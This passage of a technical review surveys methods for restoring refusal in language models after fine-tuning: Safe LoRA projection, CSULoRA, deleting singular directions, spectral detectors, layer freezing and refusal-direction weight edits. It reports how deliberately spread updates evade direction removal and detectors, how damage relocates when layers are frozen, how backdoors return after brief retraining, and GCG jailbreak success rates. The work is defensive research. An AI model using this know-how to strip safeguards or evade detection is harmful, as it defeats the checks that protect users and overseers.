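Deleting the selected layers' updates worked about as well as projecting them, and gave slightly better summaries in three of the four models. The part of the update inside the supposed safety subspace therefore contributed almost nothing. In these experiments, the subspace was useful mainly for deciding which layers' updates to delete.

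With Llama-2, the failure rate rose from 6.92% when the updates to ten layers were deleted to 8.62% when the updates to twenty were, even though deleting all the updates would return the model to 5.22%. The increase may be noise, or it may be an interaction of the kind in Prediction 4, where the remaining updates work badly without the ones they were trained with.

CSULoRA takes the gentler route of shrinking directions instead of removing them. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, build one subspace for a layer's outputs and another for its inputs, then split the update into four blocks according to whether each side lies inside. They keep the block that is inside both and multiply every other block b by

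1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref),

where E_b is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total. If the four blocks hold 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the update's squared size, E_ref is 15%, and the last three shrink to 43%, 43% and 23% of their original values. No one has to choose a threshold.

The method was tested after three passes of fine-tuning over 20,000 examples, 1,000 of which were unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse, then its score for following detailed instructions, the skill it was being trained on.

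| Repair | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2.69, 73.57 | 2.50, 76.50 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 60.58, 82.96 | 48.85, 84.42 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12, 80.89 | 4.04, 85.06 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | 52.31, 81.21 | 50.19, 86.77 |
| RESTA | 5.19, 66.47 | 6.54, 63.57 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73, 79.20 | 1.35, 85.78 |

At a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA almost fully restored Gemma's safety but did nothing for Llama. At 0.35, the threshold Hsu and colleagues used for summaries, it changed very few layers. Deleting ten layers was far too little for either model, as Prediction 5 would suggest after such a long fine-tune. CSULoRA did best on safety, but on Llama it lost 40% of the task-score gain from fine-tuning. Both the original paper and this one report a single run per setting and detect refusals by matching phrases.

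### A test that starts from capability

Repair studies often pick fine-tuning settings arbitrarily. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose them as a practitioner would, by how well the model learns its task.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, Science10k, ARC and BoolQ. A program can check answers for all of these except Alpaca, which has no standard accuracy measure. For each pair of model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings: rank 16 or 64, with updates to either two kinds of attention matrix or all linear layers. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 20 versions per pair. They then used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to assess answers to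 1,840 harmful questions from four sources.

The table shows accuracy, then the percentage of answers judged harmful. "Most accurate" means the available version with the highest accuracy, and "safest" means the one with the lowest percentage of answers judged harmful.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
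| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.94, 5.11 | 68.46, 6.93 | 67.78, 3.18 | 49.73, 2.50 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.07, 5.11 | 74.07, 3.62 | 69.93, 6.72 | 67.73, 3.29 |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.70, 27.01 | 72.78, 8.46 | 79.08, 6.94 | 78.09, 6.59 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.73, 6.80 | 77.73, 5.71 | 75.93, 9.74 | 67.80, 6.57 |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 78.15, 27.01 | 86.89, 48.74 | 85.86, 5.75 | 84.83, 4.48 |

With Llama-8B on GSM8K, the safest version of Safe LoRA lost nearly all of the new maths skill. The most accurate version lost less than a point of accuracy and was almost as safe. Qwen-4B improved in both safety and accuracy on GSM8K, but Qwen-8B got worse in both on Science10k.

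The most accurate Safe LoRA version was more harmful than the most accurate LoRA version in five of the 16 pairings of model and checkable task, and less accurate in eleven. Many of these differences are small, but they rule out any general claim that the projection improves safety without reducing accuracy.

The harmfulness figures for the safest versions are somewhat too low because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose those versions for their low harmfulness on the same questions they report. They did not pick a safest version of ordinary LoRA for comparison, which might also have looked good. The versions also differ in rank, layers and training time, so the 19-point loss on GSM8K may partly reflect a version that had learned less maths before the projection.

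Some of the accuracy gains probably don't reflect new skill. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that differences in answer format may have lowered some scores, which could help explain why Qwen-8B got only 44.43% on school maths before fine-tuning.

### When the safety score is wrong

Models fine-tuned on ARC or BoolQ, where the right answer is one letter or word, began to answer everything that way. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked one of them how to destroy the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE". Llama Guard judged many such replies unsafe, even though they gave no help with the harmful request. The drop in replies judged unsafe from 48.74% to 5.75% for Qwen-4B on ARC may therefore be due in large part to the model answering coherently again. A search for refusal phrases would also count "FALSE" as unsafe, because it contains no such phrase.

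A second judge, which decides only whether the model complied with the request, flagged more answers than Llama Guard. The two judges agreed more for larger models. For Llama-1B, harmfulness sometimes fell over the five passes while compliance rose. Hsu and colleagues' results show a similar gap between compliance and harmfulness. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 failed to refuse 86.67% of harmful requests, but its answers averaged only 2.25 on a harm scale from 1 to 5.

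Whether there is safety damage to repair can depend on which harmful questions the test uses. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Safety also tended to get worse in the first two passes through the training data and then recover, so both 8B models ended up about as safe on average as they had started.

These findings weaken any claim that a model was repaired without losing capability if the claim rests on one judge and one benchmark. Judging errors could explain a difference of two or three points, but not a fall from 95.76% to 3.03%. A convincing test would train the model until it had learned the task well, choose the repaired and unrepaired versions by the same rule, and check that the answers make sense. It would also measure abilities outside the task, which are at risk according to Prediction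 3. Over-refusal could explain why some repaired models look safer than the originals, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test for it.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption behind Safe LoRA. It reports four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

In the first, they fine-tuned each aligned model separately on maths and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update along the strongest directions of V. As controls, they used random directions from V and directions from a random matrix. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B with 25% and 50% of the directions kept. Without an update, the model scored 20% on maths and 1.74 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. The full updates raised these scores to 30% and 3.41.

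| Directions kept | Maths accuracy (25%, 50%) | Harmfulness (25%, 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest in V | 24%, 26% | 2.34, 2.61 |
| Random, from V | 23%, 25% | 1.91, 2.09 |
| From a random matrix | 23%, 25% | 1.91, 2.15 |

In this model, the strongest alignment directions preserved more of both the maths ability and the harmful behaviour, which casts doubt on Safe LoRA's assumption that these directions are safe to keep. A random subspace of the same size would have removed more of the harmful behaviour with only a small loss in maths ability.

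The share of an update's squared size that lay inside the subspace was also about the same for maths and harmful training. Safe LoRA's threshold relies on that share, so it would separate the two poorly. Hsu and colleagues found a lower similarity after purely harmful training (0.45) than after training on Alpaca (0.80). But they calculated similarity from the distance between the update and its projection, and that distance also grows with the update's size.

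The second experiment used 80% maths and 20% harmful data and removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. Ponkshe and colleagues report that maths performance and harmfulness fell together, and that removing these directions worked no better than removing random ones. This experiment is harder to assess because its results table is labelled as showing the effect of keeping the directions, not removing them, and the numbers fit that label.

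Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of the different updates. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should overlap the most, because harmful training destroys the refusal that alignment training builds. That pair did not have the largest overlap in any model or layer. In the main comparison, maths and harmful training overlapped the most. Part of this may be because both started from the aligned model, while alignment training did not. But when they replaced alignment training with training on safe answers alone, the largest overlap was between maths and this safety training, which had different starting points.

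The last experiment looked at activations. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap with each other more than with maths prompts.

Ponkshe and colleagues checked general ability and over-refusal in two of their models, and both measures stayed steady, so broad damage does not explain the results. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) gives an intuitive reason: a model must understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, and that understanding is a general ability.

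### What defenders can reply

One reply is that V is a poor way to find the subspace. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) derives its subspace from data and uses it to constrain the training itself. On Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on GSM8K, its method had a harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% for AsFT, which uses the alignment direction. These results show that a subspace can be useful, but not that it contains only safety-related directions.

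Other work finds that safety is concentrated. *Safety at One Shot* reports that the gradients from different refusal examples lie in nearly the same small subspace, which would explain why training on one example can sometimes restore refusal. But a small safety subspace can still overlap with the directions that harmless tasks use. Springer and colleagues prove that harmless fine-tuning can bend into the few sensitive directions, even though a random update would almost certainly miss them.

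Separation might also depend on how the developer trained the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produced updates almost at right angles to the model's main directions, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with over 0.4 for full training. A developer could train safety this way to make it easier to protect, but later fine-tuning could still change the model along the safety directions. The method also doesn't help someone repairing a model trained the usual way.

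A single fixed correction looks unlikely to work for every fine-tune. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compared the weight changes that made models safe again after fine-tuning in different domains. These changes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, although they had a shared effect on the models' activations. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and task skill overlap in the ordinary weights and looks for different coordinates in which they can be separated.

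The best reply to Ponkshe and colleagues is that they tested subspaces, which have no sign. An update and its opposite span the same subspace, and so overlap completely, even though one may restore refusal and the other destroy it. Orgad and colleagues used the sign of the slope to separate weights that support harmful answers from weights that suppress them, with only a small loss of general ability. Safety and skill can therefore share directions and still respond differently to a particular step along them. Selective repair is still possible, but this favours methods that measure the slope at the fine-tuned model over methods that project onto V.

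## Removing the largest directions of an update

Safe LoRA uses directions from the developer's alignment training, but a simpler repair finds the largest directions in the fine-tuning update itself and removes them. This requires only the aligned and fine-tuned weights, not safety data, task data or the base model.

### Splitting an update into directions

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For the update to one weight matrix, it gives

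Δ = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v_i is a pattern in the layer's inputs, each u_i is a pattern in its outputs, and the singular value σ_i measures how strongly the update connects the two. For an input x, piece i adds σ_i(v_iᵀx)u_i to the output. All the patterns have length 1, the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The squared size of Δ is therefore the sum of the squared singular values. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the first piece accounts for 9/11, or about 82%, of the squared size.

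A rank-16 LoRA update has at most 16 rank-one pieces per matrix, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can produce 4,096. Each piece usually changes every weight in the matrix, so removing one can undo harm spread across all the weights.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the largest directions of a weight change encode the key capabilities that fine-tuning introduced, which is a reason to remove those directions first. They should encode the loss of refusal after a purely harmful fine-tune, but after an ordinary one they might also encode the new skill.

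### Curvature in place of size

Ranking pieces by their singular values ignores how much the model uses them. On inputs X, removing piece i changes the layer's output by a squared error of

σ_i² ‖v_iᵀX‖².

Suppose one piece has a singular value of 3, and the inputs have a strength of 0.1 along its v. Another has a singular value of 1, and the inputs have a strength of 2 along its v. Removing the first piece gives an error of 0.09, while removing the second gives an error of 4, even though its singular value is smaller.

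Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, apply Optimal Brain Surgeon to singular values in order to compress language models. They keep the u's and v's fixed and treat the singular values as the parameters. Their Hessian H̄ has one row and column per singular value. Its entry for values p and q is the average, over calibration examples, of the slope of the loss along σ_p times the slope along σ_q. The saliency of a piece is then

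½ · σ_i² / [H̄⁻¹]_ii,

and after removing the set C, the kept values S change by

H̄_SS⁻¹ H̄_SC σ_C.

These are the classical formulas with singular values in place of weights. If H̄ is the identity matrix, the saliency becomes σ_i²/2, so the ranking depends only on the size of the singular values.

Safari and Hutter tested the formulas on top of SVD-LLM, a compression method that rescales each matrix by its typical inputs and then keeps the largest singular values. With 70% of the parameters removed from OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 944.57 with SVD-LLM alone, 47.27 with compensation, and 46.36 when saliency also chose the pieces to remove. Compensation produced nearly all of the gain. Saliency may have added so little because the rescaling had already made size a better guide to importance. The gains were much smaller on LLaMA-2-7B, where perplexity fell from 253.40 to 232.76 and Safari and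 Hutter applied only a tenth of the calculated compensation. Both compressed models remained far worse than the originals, which had perplexities of 10.86 and 5.47.

A safety repair could use the same mathematics with little computation, because a rank-16 update needs only a 16-by-16 Hessian for each matrix. It would also need the slope of the safety loss, as Prediction 1 implies. If G is the gradient of that loss with respect to the matrix, removing piece i changes the loss by about −σ_i u_iᵀGv_i. A negative value means removal should help. Compensation fitted to task data would bring back the risk in Prediction 2, because the kept pieces would grow to replace what the removed ones did.

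### Two directions are enough after a short fine-tune

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested the simplest version, which ranks pieces of the update by size and leaves the kept ones unchanged. They trained four aligned models on 5 to 100 harmful examples for three passes, using rank-16 LoRA on only the four attention matrices in each layer. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and matched a stock refusal phrase.

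The table shows the share of harmful requests refused after removing directions from every adapted matrix. Each range covers three training runs at each of five dataset sizes, excluding runs that did not destroy refusal.

| Directions removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random ones | 0.00–0.14 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.26 | 0.00–0.26 |
| Largest one | 0.04–0.98 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
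| Largest two | 0.76–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest four | 0.94–0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Removing two directions also restored refusal on other harmful requests, though less completely. Over 12 runs, refusal on a separate benchmark, StrongREJECT, was 0.938 in the original models, 0.003 after fine-tuning and 0.818 after the repair. The repair did not cause over-refusal on XSTest, where the repaired models refused 0.8% of safe prompts, compared with 3.5% for the originals.

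The random removals are a weak control because they delete much less of the update. Two random pieces out of 16 hold an eighth of the update's squared size on average, whereas the largest two held about 69% after training on 100 harmful examples. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effects of direction and size.

Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so. On the same kind of Llama fine-tune, they shrank the whole update to at most 17% of its original size without changing its direction, and refusal returned only to between 0.28 and 0.70. Removing the two largest directions left about 56% of the size, yet refusal returned to at least 0.76. The two directions therefore do much more harm than the rest of the update, even allowing for their size. According to Prediction 5, a fixed deletion can work only if harm is concentrated in this way. Adding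 only those two directions to the aligned model would be a more direct test.

### Longer and broader training

Training changes that customers could easily make for legitimate reasons weakened the repair. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing two directions had restored refusal to 0.99 of its original rate. When Lee and colleagues adapted all seven large matrices in each layer instead of four, this fell to 0.74. When they also trained for eight passes over the data, it fell to 0.35.

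The next table follows the seven-matrix runs on 100 harmful examples. The fourth column is an estimate calculated from the two before it.

| Passes over the data | Average size of update | Share of squared size in largest two | Size left after removal | Refusal after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.323 | 55% | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 59% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
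| 5 | 0.614 | 60% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.697 | 61% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The repair got worse even though the largest two directions held a growing share of the update, which on a simple reading of Prediction 5 should have improved it. It got worse because the whole update was growing too, and the part left after the deletion tripled in size between the first pass and the eighth. If that part's direction and the curvature had stayed the same, the damage it caused would have grown about ninefold. Prediction 5 allows for this because it depends on the damage that remains, but concentration alone isn't enough to predict whether a fixed deletion will work.

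The harm may also have spread into smaller directions during longer training. The table can't show whether this happened, because it lists the size of each direction and not its effect on refusal. The repair fails entirely if someone deliberately spreads the update over many directions.

Lee and colleagues tested removal only on LoRA updates, which may be unusually well suited to it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA adds new high-ranking singular directions to a model's weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a released medical model, compared 319 weight matrices before and after specialisation. The changes spanned layers and matrix types, and many matrices had changed along many directions. Removing two directions from each matrix would probably leave most of an update like this in place.

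A successful removal may also be easy to reverse. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a hidden trigger in the prompt switches on. After several kinds of one-step weight edit, including removal of singular directions, they retrained the models on five examples. One pass restored most of the backdoors to a success rate of at least 91.7%, and a second restored all of them to 100%. The loss during the first pass was up to 5.7 times lower than in training from scratch, so part of the backdoor had probably survived the edits. Refusal may behave differently, and retraining on harmless data would be a milder test.

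### The cost on mixed data

Repairing a fine-tuning update matters when it contains a useful skill as well as harmful behavior, because a provider can discard an update that teaches only harm. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions. Removing the four largest directions of each update restored refusal to between 0.98 and 1.00 in all nine runs.

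The smallest removal that restored at least 80% of the original refusal rate was one direction in two runs, two directions in six runs and four in the remaining run. The two largest directions made up 65% to 67% of the update's squared size in every run, so the singular values didn't indicate how many directions to remove. Someone using the method would have to try several numbers of directions and test refusal each time, as with IRR's deletion shares.

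The measured loss of task skill depends greatly on the metric. After the smallest successful removal, the models kept on average 98% of the likelihood gain from fine-tuning but only 28% of the ROUGE-L gain.

Likelihood measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer when it sees all the correct preceding words. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in the same order, in an answer the model writes. A repaired model could therefore return to its old writing style and still predict the reference answers well. Users see the model's own answers, so the lower ROUGE-L figure is at least as relevant to them. But it comes from only 50 answers per run, and different wording doesn't always mean a worse answer.

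Prediction 3 concerns abilities that a task score leaves out. Here, even within a single task, most of the loss that showed up on another measure did not show up in likelihood. Readers of a study that reported only likelihood would have concluded that the repair barely reduced task performance.

Removing two directions also became less reliable with larger amounts of harmless data. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues combined 100 harmful examples with 400 harmless ones that taught a particular answer style. Removing two directions restored refusal to 0.78 on average. Removing four restored it to at least 0.91 in all nine such mixtures, which had up to 800 harmless examples. The added style may have accounted for some of the largest directions, leaving more of the harmful change in smaller ones.

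### Projection against plain shrinkage

Lee and colleagues used a similar projection on Llama-3.1-8B to test whether shrinking the update could by itself explain Safe LoRA's results. When they projected every adapted matrix, between 8% and 17% of the update's size remained. As a control, they shrank each original update to the same size as its projected version without changing its direction. As a second control, they projected the update onto a random subspace of the same dimension.

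| Fine-tune on 100 harmful examples | Projection | Plain shrinkage | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four matrices, three passes | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 | 0.02–0.22 |
| Seven matrices, five passes | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Update deliberately spread out | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.44–0.78 |

Projection restored more refusal than shrinkage on the ordinary fine-tunes, so the alignment directions contributed to the recovery there, but the two methods worked equally well on the deliberately spread update. Lee and colleagues found the same result with another update designed to get around the removal of two directions.

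Ponkshe and colleagues found that alignment directions preserve harmful behaviour better than random ones do, which seems to conflict with the first two rows. They compared subspaces that kept equal shares of the update, whereas in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the random subspace kept 42% to 46% of the update's size, several times more than the alignment projection did. The two studies would be easier to compare if the random projection were shrunk to the same size as the alignment projection.

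The favourable results also required projecting every matrix. When Lee and colleagues projected only the matrices whose similarity to their projection was below 0.5, refusal stayed at or below 0.04 on both ordinary fine-tunes. Full projection removes at least 83% of the update's size, and these fine-tunes contained no useful skill. The experiment therefore supports the choice of directions but doesn't show that a customer's skill would survive full projection.

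### Warning signs in the singular values

A provider would like to know in advance when removing two directions will fail. Lee and colleagues tried a detector based on the participation ratio,

(Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴,

which measures how many directions share the update. It is 16 for 16 equal singular values and 1 if only one value is nonzero. For the values 3, 1 and 1, it is 121/83, or about 1.5. They divided the ratio by 16, the rank of the update, and flagged unusually high results. To set the threshold, they used 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and allowed at most 5% false alarms.

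The detector caught only 3 of the 14 failed repairs, all of them deliberately spread updates. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes. The missed updates scored 0.30 to 0.37, well below the threshold of 0.546. This is unsurprising, because longer training made updates larger and slightly more concentrated. The detector flags updates with a flat spread of singular values, but ordinary failures have another cause. Adding the size of the part left after removal to the detector might help, since that size grew as the repair got worse.

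Other properties of the update are more informative, though they may not transfer between training methods. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 LoRA updates for Llama-3.2-3B and trained a classifier on the sizes, shapes and directions of their pieces. The classifier distinguished normal updates from altered ones without error, but on only 11 test cases. A score based on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful answers across 24 updates.

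Paul then tested a classifier on updates built directly from activation patterns. The harmful updates it had been trained on all came from preference training with the preferences reversed. The classifier rated all of the activation-based updates healthier than every update from preference training, even though models using these updates could no longer write coherent text. A provider relying on such a classifier would need examples from each training method it might encounter.

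### Freezing layers moves the damage

If the harmful change always occurred in the same layers, a repair could be limited to those layers. Lee and colleagues tested this by preventing the change instead of deleting it. They first located the damage in six fine-tuned models by replacing a damaged model's internal state after one layer with the aligned model's state, for each word of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, replacing the state after layer 12 restored almost no refusals, while replacing it after layer 15 restored refusal to between 0.77 and 0.91.

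They then froze layers 0 to 17, which include that transition, and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell to 0.01 or less, and the point where copying the state restored refusal moved up to layer 27 or 28. In the other five models, with their own early layers frozen, refusal fell to 0.04 or less, and the transition again lay above the frozen layers.

Freezing reduced harm somewhat. Across the six models, the share of answers that had no refusal phrase but were classified as safe by Llama Guard rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these answers repeated the request and added a legal or ethical warning.

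The defence worked much better when only a few examples were harmful. With 5 harmful examples in 100, Llama with frozen layers refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned most of the task. Without freezing, it refused 0% to 10%. With 15 harmful examples, Llama refused only 8% to 14% even with frozen layers. Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a little harmful material.

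These results narrow the scope of Prediction 5. One fine-tune may concentrate its harm in a few layers or directions, but another can produce the same behaviour in different ones. Ponkshe and colleagues likewise found no individual layer that cleanly separated safety from general learning. So a repair that deletes updates would have to locate the harm again in each fine-tuned model.

### Writing refusal back into the weights

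Another approach strengthens refusal directly and leaves the harmful update in place. It uses the refusal direction, a model's average internal activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. In Lee and colleagues' aligned models, removing this direction cut refusal from at least 0.92 to at most 0.06.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, add the direction permanently to the weights with a method called ROSI. For each matrix that writes to the model's main internal state, the edit is

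W′ = W + α r w̄ᵀ,

where r is the refusal direction, w̄ is the average row of W and α sets the strength. An input x therefore receives an extra push of α(w̄ᵀx)r, which doesn't depend directly on whether the request is harmful.

Abu Shairah and colleagues tried this on four Dolphin models, whose developers had deliberately trained them not to refuse. Safe responses rose by 22.5 to 36 percentage points. But the models had so little refusal left that the researchers had to add instructions to reject harmful requests before they could measure a useful direction. Without those instructions, the edit made three of the four models less safe.

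Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, avoid this problem by taking r from the aligned model. Their method, SPECTRA, also tries to make the push depend on the request. It collects a layer's outputs on harmful requests, finds their strongest singular directions and builds the projection Π onto them. The new weights are

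W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW.

If the original output is h = Wx, the new output is h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The added term is large only if Πh, the part of h inside the harmful-request subspace, already points along r. As a result, in one model the added term was much more selective when r was the aligned model's direction than when it was the fine-tuned model's own.

Chhabra and colleagues tested five public models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks. GCG is a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters to a request.

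| Model | Plain requests: before, after | GCG: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 0, 0 | 31, 6 |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 0, 0 | 66, 43 |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 0, 0 | 62, 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B, medicine | 1, 0 | 36, 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 21, 0 | 66, 1 |

Only the last model had clearly lost refusal on plain requests. The other results mostly show greater resistance to jailbreaks, but without the aligned models' scores, it is unclear how much of the vulnerability fine-tuning caused. Task scores changed little, although the finance version of Gemma lost five points on BoolQ.

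SPECTRA raised refusals of ordinary harmless instructions by 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 for ROSI and 94 for a method that adds the refusal direction to activations while the model runs. Those instructions came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless examples used to calculate the refusal direction. XSTest's safe prompts would be a harder test. The subspace keeps about half or more of the available directions, so it is less narrow than the method's description suggests. Chhabra and colleagues chose its size and the strength of the edit separately for each model.

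Lee and colleagues had much less success when they added the refusal direction to the activations of badly damaged models. Their best setting for Llama restored the refusal rate on harmful requests only to 0.37. One setting for Qwen restored it to 0.98, almost the original 0.99, which would have looked like a complete repair if they had tested only harmful requests. But that setting also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from zero to 0.66.

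Part of the difference may be that SPECTRA's test models still refused most plain requests, so a small change was enough. Chhabra and colleagues also examined where the refusal signal had weakened in the medical Llama model. The edited layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than before fine-tuning. This was because earlier layers were sending it different inputs, and changes to its own weights caused almost none of the loss. Deleting the update in that layer would therefore have restored very little, whereas adding to its weights could compensate for damage in earlier layers.
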